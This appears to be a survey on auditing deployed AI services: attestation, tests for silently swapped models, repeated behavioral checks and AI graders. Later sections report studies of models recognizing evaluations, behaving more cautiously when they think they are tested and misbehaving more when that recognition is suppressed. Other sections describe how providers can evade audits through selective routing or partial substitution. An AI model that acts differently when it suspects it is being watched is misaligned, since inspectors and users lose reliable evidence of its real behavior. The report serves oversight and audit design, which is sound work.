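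4. The inspector checks that the answers come from the committed set and calculates the result as usual.

A provider that wants to be confident of passing has to change answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues simulated this with COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, where the provider tried to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups. The provider had to change 39 of 1,389 answers under an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the protocol. With 50 verification queries, the protocol raised the chance of detection from 68 to 90 percent. On a hate-speech data set with a tiny gap and a small minority group, the chance rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

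The gain depends on how much risk the provider will take. Making 156 changes gives it a good chance of passing whichever sample the inspector draws. If it accepted roughly even odds, it could make about 78 changes, the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, with the same 68 percent risk of detection.

The inspector would only have to run ready-made software, and fetching an answer from a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second. However, the provider has to cooperate, and because it knows every candidate query, it can still treat all of them better than its users' queries. The inspector therefore needs verification queries as well.

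### Attestation of the running software

Hardware attestation checks which software produced the answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates the software inside it from the rest of the machine. When software loads there, the chip computes a hash, a short value that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a protected key. A verifier confirms that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker and that the hash matches the approved software. The signed record can also cover the question and the answer, which ties that reply to the software.

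In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use attestation to link an audit to the service people use afterwards. The test runs inside the sealed environment, and the result goes into a public log together with the model's fingerprint. Later, each reply a user receives comes with proof that the same model produced it. Their prototype generated only about 2 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They expected that graphics processors with the same protection could reduce the extra cost to about fivefold.

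Attesting a single component is already practical. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a particular safety filter ran before a reply went out. This made replies about a third slower, and checking the proof took 5 milliseconds. The check caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the reply or the proof. But one of the filters caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, so an inspector could have valid proof that a filter ran even though it missed nearly half of what it should have stopped.

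Attestation would suit a non-specialist well, because software does the checking and reports a match or a mismatch. It is an identity check, much like reading the software version in a car. The inspector should run it on replies to an ordinary account, since a provider could attest one server and send most of its users to another. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the sealed environment, an up-to-date record of the approved software, and trust in the hardware vendor. The approved software might contain a rule for recognizing tests, which specialists would have to look for at type approval.

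An inspector who can't read code might eventually get help from an AI auditor inside the sealed environment. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes such an auditor, which reads a company's private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. An inspector could ask it whether any standing instruction treats government accounts differently. The system can't prevent the company from planting text in its files to mislead the auditor, but it keeps a signed record that would later show what the auditor read.

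### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see much more than a system's answers to their questions. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about how the system behaves on untested inputs. Black-box tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, and they can't show whether a behavior comes from the model or its filters.

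Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal activity, and permission to retrain it. Auditors could then search mathematically, instead of by trial and error, for inputs that cause harmful behavior, and find abilities that training has suppressed but not removed. They also want auditors to have documents and training data. In one of their examples, a model may flatter its users' political views. Black-box testers can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If auditors could show that the model's internal activity contains no representation of a user's politics, they would have stronger evidence that the model won't adapt to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

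Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, agree that some claims need deeper access but argue that the amount of access should depend on the claim. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. They doubt that auditors need more for New York City's hiring law, which concerns selection rates, because auditors who know what the applicants are like can estimate those rates by sampling. They also point out that a black-box audit doesn't necessarily require a technically proficient auditor.

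Both arguments are sound for their intended claims, but Cen and Alur go too far in saying that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice. That holds only if the provider treats the inspector and the public the same way, and Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to future work. Deeper access doesn't remove this problem, because the weights an auditor examines may not be the ones that answer users.

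A claim is narrow enough for a non-specialist to verify if it concerns behavior they can observe, specifies the questions and the period, and comes with some evidence that users get the same treatment as the inspector.

| Claim | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| The system gave this harmful answer on this date | A saved transcript, even if the provider recognized the test |
| A customer who asks for a person reaches one | An ordinary account and wording that customers use |
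| The system gets at most 5 percent of questions of this kind wrong | Enough representative questions that the provider can't recognize |
| The inspector and the public get the same answers | A second source and an independent estimate of honest mismatches |
| The approved software produced this answer | Attestation |

A non-specialist can't certify that a system never gives dangerous advice, has no hidden abilities or makes its decisions for acceptable reasons. Even specialists word their conclusions cautiously when they have only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies. In its sample conclusion for the lowest level, the auditors state that they had three weeks and API access and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at that level costs an estimated $300,000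 to $600,000 and still can't detect deliberate concealment.

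## Experiments on detecting that a served model has changed

Without attestation, an inspector has to infer from a system's answers whether someone has replaced or altered the model. Inspectors of gaming machines can compare the installed software's signature with the approved one, but an AI provider's software stays on its own servers. Since 2024, researchers have developed several inexpensive tests, mostly for customers who suspect a reseller of charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one.

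An identity check can test whether a system has changed since the last inspection or whether it is the approved one, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. If a provider installs an approved update, the system has changed but is still approved. If a reseller has served the wrong model since the first day, comparing its answers with those from the last inspection would not reveal the problem, because the model has not changed.

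*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that the same statistical test can answer both questions, because only the reference sample has to change. To check whether a system is the same as last time, the inspector needs stored answers from the same service. To check whether it is the approved one, they need answers from a copy they can trust. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its maker has published the weights, specialists can run that copy themselves. Otherwise the usual reference is the maker's own service. This works for checking a reseller, but to check the maker, the inspector depends on answers that specialists stored at type approval.

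### Comparing two piles of answers

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses among them. A log probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Some providers return log probabilities with the answer.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. Model equality testing therefore compares sets of answers. In the basic version, the tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the system and the same number from the reference. For each prompt, software counts the positions at which the answers differ, then calculates whether answers from different sets differ more than answers from the same set. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, it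 can pool the two sets, split them again at random and repeat the calculation many times.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against alterations such as coarser rounding of the weights. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) offering Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, which is little for a yearly inspection but adds up for hourly checks.

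### Prompts on which two words are tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cut the cost with a method called B3IT, which uses only the first word of each answer. At temperature zero, most prompts get the same first word every time, and a small change to the model usually doesn't alter it. On some prompts, however, two words are practically tied, and either may appear. Chauvin and colleagues attribute these ties to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and to small run-to-run differences caused by server load. Even a tiny change to the weights can break a tie, so that one of the two words stops appearing.

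The procedure has three steps:

1. Software sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer.
2. It stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts as the reference sample.
3. At each later check, it draws three answers to each of the five prompts and compares them with the stored ones.

Fifteen one-word answers, three for each of five prompts, can be enough to detect a change. Suppose that two words are equally likely on each prompt. If nothing has changed, the three answers to one prompt all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent, so agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The probability of agreement on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. If a change has broken all five ties, the three answers to each prompt always agree.

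A real change might leave one of the ties intact. An inspector could catch more of these cases by treating agreement on four of the five prompts as a sign of change, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 1.6 percent. Even a 0.1 percent rate would produce eight or nine false alarms a year if the software checked hourly.

B3IT uses a score instead of this all-or-nothing rule. It measures how far the words' shares have moved from the stored shares for each prompt, then averages the results over the five prompts. In the example with two equally likely words, a prompt scores 0.5 if all three draws agree and about 0.17 if they split two to one.

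Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open-weight models, which they altered by further training, by deleting some of the weights or by adding random noise. It achieved a ROC AUC of 0.9, which is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen altered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't give a false alarm rate, which depends on the score chosen as the threshold for failing a system. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For the same money, the next-best black-box method, a version of model equality testing, reached 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the alteration was a single training step on a single example.

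On commercial services, the first difficulty is finding suitable prompts. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on up to 78 percent of 131 endpoints and the full five on 69 percent. They left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these percentages are a poor guide to the most expensive models. A prompt with a tie on one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to have one on a different model, so specialists would have to find new prompts for every system and probably after every approved update.

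The live trial used an earlier set of endpoints. Software checked 53 of them once a day for 23 days, and Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the score stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. They found eight such changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may have a similar explanation. The trial can't measure how many changes the method missed, because nobody outside the providers knows how many there were.

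### Asking for a random choice

When asked to pick a number at random, a language model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and which ones it picks most often varies between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this tendency, called distributional fingerprint auditing. The test has five multiple-choice questions, three in English and two in Chinese, with options such as numbers, letters or colors. Software asks each question 50 times, for 250 requests in total, and counts the answers. For the reference sample, the software has already asked a trusted service each question 1,000 times.

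Suppose the trusted model picked the number 7 in 600 of its 1,000 answers, while the system under test picks it in 20 of 50. A standard chi-squared test gives this question a p-value of about 0.005, meaning chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.5 percent of the time. To combine the p-values of the five questions, the software calculates T, the average of tan[π(1/2 − p)] over the questions. The combined p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the average, while a very small one adds a lot. If the other four questions all have p-values of 0.5, the combined value is 0.025. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the system fails even though only one question revealed a difference.

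Miao and colleagues took 16 models, including several released in 2026, and substituted each one for each of the other 15. In all 240 combinations, the average evidence against the substitute was clearly stronger than the evidence against the genuine model. For four models examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time. Auditing one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reusable reference sample cost at most $0.96.

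The 99.5 percent average barely reflects false alarms, because only one in 16 comparisons involved a genuine model. Even if 5 percent of genuine models failed, as the 0.05 limit allows, the average would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Most systems in a real inspection program would presumably be genuine, so false alarms would matter much more.

The fingerprints can also help identify the substitute. In simulations with ten answers per question, the software picked the right model out of the 15 candidates 99.9 percent of the time. This could save specialists some work after a referral, if the substitute is one of the candidates.

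### Tests that need more access

Log probabilities contain much more information than the words a model outputs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a system the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the software compares averages over several requests. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The method was also better at detecting small changes, with an AUC of 0.915 compared with 0.670 for model equality testing.

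The obstacle to this test is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned them on request. A provider can also make the test more expensive without forbidding it. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter.

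*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that requires little from the provider, but the tester has to run an authentic copy of the model, which is demanding. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and has the local copy answer every prompt 100 times. For each prompt, software ranks the service's answer among the 100 local ones by how predictable its words are to the authentic model. The service's answers should land evenly across the ranks if it runs the same model, so bunching means that something is different.

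This method detected hidden instructions designed to switch off a model's safety training. Its power, averaged over every possible share of affected requests, was 86 to 90 percent. On the same prompts, its average power was at most 13 percent against models whose weights the researchers had rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save money. It can't check a model whose weights are secret, which rules out most of the best-known chatbots.

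| Test | Usual reference | What the service must return | Answers per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy, or the same service earlier | Text | About 250 |
| B3IT | The same service earlier | One word, at temperature zero | 15 |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | A trusted service | A short choice | 250 |
| Log probability tracking | The same service earlier | One token with log probabilities | About 10 |
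| Rank-based uniformity test | A copy that the tester runs | Text | 100 |

### Harmless changes and changes that matter

Most of these tests react to any difference in the answers, even one that no user would mind. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its configuration in 26 ways. With minor changes, such as a neutral standing instruction or a lower limit on answer length, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of the time, but some of the other models often failed. When the standing instructions asked for something like direct answers or a particular format, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol never passed with any of the larger changes it faced, such as a new persona.

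The difference detected can be even more trivial. One provider left out the space at the beginning of every answer from a Mistral model, and model equality testing flagged the service every time. In the paper that introduced the rank-based uniformity test, restoring the space lowered the detection rate to 21 percent.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to ignore such things. It asks about obscure facts with numerical answers, near the limit of the approved model's knowledge. Nearly all models get common facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary between attempts. For some facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models don't share. The test counts how many answers differ from the stored ones, whether or not they are correct.

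Fang and colleagues tested five models in six configurations, including one that cast the model as a customer-support assistant. Model equality testing raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials with the genuine model. KBF raised no false alarms and detected all 60 substitutions. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67.

KBF also reduces to a rule that anyone can apply. When Fang and colleagues asked the genuine Claude Sonnet 4.6 its 224 questions again, about three answers differed. Because that count could be low by chance, the method assumes that the true rate of differing answers could be as high as about 4.4 percent. It flags a system only if, at that rate, chance would produce so many differences less than 5 percent of the time. The threshold works out at 16, so a written procedure could tell the inspector to refer the system if 16 or more answers don't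 match the list.

A test that ignores the configuration is better for customers who want to check that they are getting the model they paid for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents another test for checking resellers, deliberately leaves out changes to temperature and similar settings because a reseller earns nothing extra from them. An inspector, however, can't ignore the configuration. If an airline edits its chatbot's standing instructions and the chatbot stops mentioning the refund deadline, KBF would correctly find that the model is the same, and the chatbot would pass. Distributional fingerprint auditing might detect the edit, but it might also fail an airline that had only corrected a typo.

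No threshold resolves this, because the two kinds of test measure different things. At type approval, specialists would have to decide which parts of the system the operator may change freely, and then choose a test that is unaffected by changes to those parts. The inspector could check standing instructions more simply by asking the operator for the text and comparing it with the approved version, but would then have to trust that the system uses the text the operator provided.

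### Selective routing and hidden reasoning

A provider that recognizes the test can send the inspector's requests to the approved model and everyone else's to another one. Fixed questions make this easy because few customers send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, or request a random number 50 times in a row. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught routing requests this way would suffer more than one that failed to announce an update. That may deter a large company, but it doesn't give the inspector a way to catch the provider.

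Renewing the questions helps, and specialists can generate new KBF questions privately for a few dollars. Fang and colleagues found that the test still worked after they reworded the questions in several ways, but they don't claim it would work against a provider that recognizes every question. The rank-based uniformity test uses prompts from real conversations, which are harder to single out, but its developers haven't tested it against a provider that knows the method.

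A provider can also send a random share of all requests to a cheaper model without trying to recognize who sent them, which makes the change harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of KBF questions, detection reached 95 percent once a budget model handled 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute of a similar class had to handle 22 to 55 percent. A provider that replaced the model for one request in 20 would probably go undetected.

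*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing partial replacement from harmless configuration changes. A new configuration tends to make all the answers slightly more or less typical of the approved model, whereas partial replacement adds a few very untypical answers. The method corrects for the shift that all the answers share, then counts the very untypical answers that remain. But a pass covers only the requests in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, gives this as the reason passing model equality testing doesn't certify a service as faithful.

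Models that write out their reasoning before they answer pose another difficulty. B3IT needs the first word of a model's output, which for these models is the first word of the reasoning. Two of the 131 endpoints hid the reasoning completely, so Chauvin and colleagues couldn't apply the method to them. Some services let the tester switch reasoning off, but the inspector would then be checking a setting that most users may not have. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or down to the lowest level wherever they could, so their results don't show how well the test works on a system that reasons at length before answering.

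### A change is not the same as a deterioration

None of these tests measures whether the answers have become better or worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of Llama services with the gap in their scores on a set of programming problems. The distance accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in the gap. In one case, two versions of a model were far apart although both failed nearly all the problems, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

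This problem gets worse as tests become more sensitive. Log probability tracking can detect a single training step, which a user would be unlikely to notice, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. One of the changes it found in commercial services was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text.

Tests can also miss changes that users would care about. An operator could switch off a content filter or put the wrong prices in a booking database without changing the system's reply to "x". Chauvin and colleagues mention a provider that makes answers shorter at busy times, which could leave the first token unchanged. An inspector therefore has to ask questions about behavior whether or not a test gives a warning.

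### Whether a layperson could run and read these tests

Once specialists have chosen the questions and the threshold, an inspector could easily run the software by pressing a button, waiting a few minutes and checking whether the score is above or below the threshold. Some of the tests don't need software. Someone could ask the 250 multiple-choice questions by hand, each in a new conversation, in about an hour at 15 seconds per question. KBF is quicker because it puts up to ten questions in one message, and the inspector can compare the replies with a printed list. If the chatbot can search the web, though, it might look up the right answers and spoil the comparison.

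The public version of a chatbot usually has no temperature setting and doesn't show log probabilities, so B3IT and log probability tracking need a technical connection to the service. The operator would have to provide a connection to the same system customers use, including its standing instructions and filters. The experiments mostly tested bare models, and in all of them researchers set up the tests and software sent the requests. It is still unknown how well these methods work when an ordinary inspector uses them on a finished product.

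I would expect inspectors to make most of their mistakes when interpreting the result, if the form allowed them. "No change found" means only that the answers didn't differ enough to cross the threshold, but an inspector could easily write "no change" instead. It is just as easy to misread a positive result as proof of cheating. Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found that seven failed. They don't accuse anyone, because finding the cause would take further evidence.

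Failing every system that has changed would also be a mistake. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes happened at random at that rate, about 58 percent of endpoints would change at least once between yearly inspections. Many of those changes would be improvements or routine maintenance.

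A more sensible rule would be to fail a provider for changes it didn't announce. The provider would keep a dated list of changes, the software would record when the answers shifted, and the inspector would check that every shift had an entry. The inspector wouldn't have to make any judgment about AI, but would need the list. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so a regulator would probably have to make such lists compulsory.

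## Experiments on repeating behavioral tests

An identity check can show that a system has changed, but not whether it behaves worse. The simplest way to find out is to ask the same questions again and compare the scores, though an early attempt with GPT-4 showed that this comparison can be misleading.

### Five hundred prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. GPT-4's decline made headlines, including Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Fortune (2023) reported the figures as if the researchers had repeatedly asked about a single number, 17077.

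Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, and they tried 500 composite numbers with no factors below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check, even when it listed them.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. Their breakdown of the June answers implies a score of 2.4 percent on the primes and 99.8 percent on the composites. The March version probably did well on the composites because many were easy. They were chosen at random from a range in which more than half of all composites are even.

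The fall to 51.1 percent coincided with much shorter answers. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". On a second task, counting numbers with a certain property, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent as the written steps disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability, since a slightly different prompt might bring it out again. The difference between behavior and ability matters less to an inspector, because users get whatever the system answers. But the inspector's report should say that the system no longer works through problems when asked, which is more accurate than saying it has become worse at math.

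A checklist therefore needs questions with different right answers. If the correct answer to all 50 refund questions is "no", a chatbot that refuses every refund gets full marks. The marking also has to separate the answer from any text around it. In a programming test, Chen and colleagues passed code only if it ran exactly as returned. The June version had started to add text around its code, so it failed whether or not the code was correct.

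### An instrument that states its own precision

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a repeat test like a laboratory scale, which has to give the same reading twice before anyone trusts it. The test has three sets of questions:

- Thirty questions on self-interest ask whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs.
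- Thirty questions on oversight ask whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- Thirty-five clearly harmful requests, from a standard set called HarmBench, test whether it refuses.

The self-interest and oversight questions each come in six wordings, and the model answers everything twice, for a total of 790 replies. A second language model, the grader, sorts each reply into a category. For the self-interest questions, for example, the categories are seeking the extra resource, declining it and hedging, and only declining counts as "aligned". The score is the share of aligned replies. To check the grader, Kaplan labeled 20 replies and an AI assistant labeled 60. The grader agreed with them on 96 percent of the replies that took a clear position, and on 71 of 72 in a separate check of refusals.

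Kaplan measured false alarms by comparing each model's two sets of replies, which should differ only by chance. Across 40 versions of the models, 3 of 120 comparisons produced a false alarm (a statistically significant difference), with two for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests. Inspections a year apart would probably produce more, because the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

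The smallest change the test would detect 80 percent of the time depends on how consistently the model answers. For self-interest, it was about 3 points when the model gave the aligned answer 95 percent of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better grader would help little, since the grader caused at most 16 percent of the noise in the comparisons Kaplan analyzed.

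Kaplan created drift of known strength by giving two small open-weight models further training on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and the tester can switch this off. Changes in the table are relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
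|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the test did not detect the change until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, it clearly detected the change at 50 percent, though the 4.7-point fall at 25 percent was within the noise. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, fell by 19 points at 75 percent and 31 points at 100 percent. Even a little reasoning hid most of the change in Qwen. When 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from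 21 points to 5.

Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly affected direct answers, or that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to take effect again. Either way, an operator who shortens the reasoning to save money could expose a fault that the inspector could not have seen. The inspection record should state the reasoning setting, and the inspector should test both settings if the operator can provide them.

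A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behavior, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Even training on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but they are a good reason to repeat refusal tests after an update that seems unrelated to safety. The study covers two small models and no real provider updates, so its precision figures are only a rough guide to larger products.

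### Wording, language and length

Rewording a whole set of requests seems to change the total score only slightly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), average refusal rates stayed between 75 and 82 percent when the researchers rephrased or translated harmful requests. Only 6 of 20 changes were statistically significant, and most of those made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which gave unsafe answers 5.9 points more often when the requests were in Chinese. The comparisons were small, so they could easily have missed other effects.

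Responses to individual requests are less stable than totals. According to *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), which tested older GPT-4-series models, a refusal that looks firm in one wording may disappear after slight rephrasing. An inspector can therefore compare totals over many requests, but shouldn't conclude much from a single wording of one request.

Format matters more for some behaviors. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a 24-point gap in flattery scores between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. If a new edition of a checklist turned statements into questions, the scores could change substantially even if the system hadn't changed.

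There is less evidence on conversation length. Kaplan put 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice before each question, as if the model had given it. The unmodified Qwen's self-interest score barely moved, but the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it used up its token limit on reasoning. With 100 exchanges of correct advice, it answered every question. Kaplan also cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed by the second test. A checklist of single questions would not cover long conversations.

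### The choice of grader

Changing the grader can affect the result more than changing the wording. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, used two OpenAI models to grade the same 190 replies. GPT-4o judged that 12.1 percent complied with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 judged that 4.7 percent did. If a single product had given those replies and the limit were 10 percent, it would have failed under GPT-4o and passed under GPT-5.2.

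Changing the grader can reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a study in which attacks succeeded 24 percent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded by a fixed rule, but 64 and 36 percent when graded by ChatGPT. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between graders on individual replies. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), disagreement between graders depended on the kind of harm and the criterion.

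Grader errors matter more when a test is repeated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI graders with human labels on 6,442 samples and finds that the graders' mistakes inflate reported failure rates. For some attack methods that try many variants of a request until one works, much of the apparent success came from replies that the grader wrongly marked as harmful.

Kaplan argues that a grader's errors cancel out when the same grader marks the old and new replies. This makes an AI grader more suitable for detecting change than for applying a pass mark, where its errors don't cancel. However, someone may update the grader between inspections, so it is safer to store the old replies and have one grader mark both sets on the same day. For a pass mark, inspectors can avoid relying on an AI grader by using questions that a person can check against a printed answer.

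### How well models recognize a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. They showed each transcript to a model and asked questions about it, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five of 20 candidate questions. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

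Across 12 models, the ROC AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues likewise found that recognition improved with model size across 15 open-weight ones (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*).

The models also mistook a lot of real use for testing. In one experiment on real coding sessions, they answered "test" 41 percent of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies and 60 percent when Gemini models had. The style of the replies therefore affects the measurement, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for it. They regard their results as an upper limit on recognition because they asked the models directly. They didn't measure whether models think about testing unprompted or act on it.

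Models' internal activity provides evidence that they can recognize tests without being prompted to do so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that found signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a programming test, 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 percent of real conversations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B distinguished existing safety tests from real use.

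Models seldom mention in their replies that they recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave an honesty test to six open-weight models, and in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies a grader found no sign that the model knew it was a test. An inspector therefore can't rule out recognition by reading the transcript. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, rather than on how realistic the scenario looked, so inspectors may be able to make recognition less likely by asking for things that customers want.

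### Whether recognition changes behavior

Models that mention being tested often behave more cautiously. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sent 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6 percent when it described the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8 percent when it described the request as a test of its safety. But the requests that look most like safety tests may also be the most obviously harmful. To try to isolate the cause, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. This changed its behavior, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of which sentences made refusals more common.

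*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that six models refused test prompts more often than prompts from ordinary use, by 7.5 to 13.0 points. Here too, the two groups of prompts may differ in what they ask for.

Experiments that alter a model's recognition of tests provide better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning increased covert misbehavior, and adding them reduced it.

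Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. According to Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that there are no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect vary between models.

Other studies find little or no effect. Kaplan cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not the models said they were being tested. Kaplan also checked for an effect on the drift test. Two AI graders rated how much its questions looked like a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Across the 30 self-interest questions, these ratings had essentially no correlation with how much the answers drifted.

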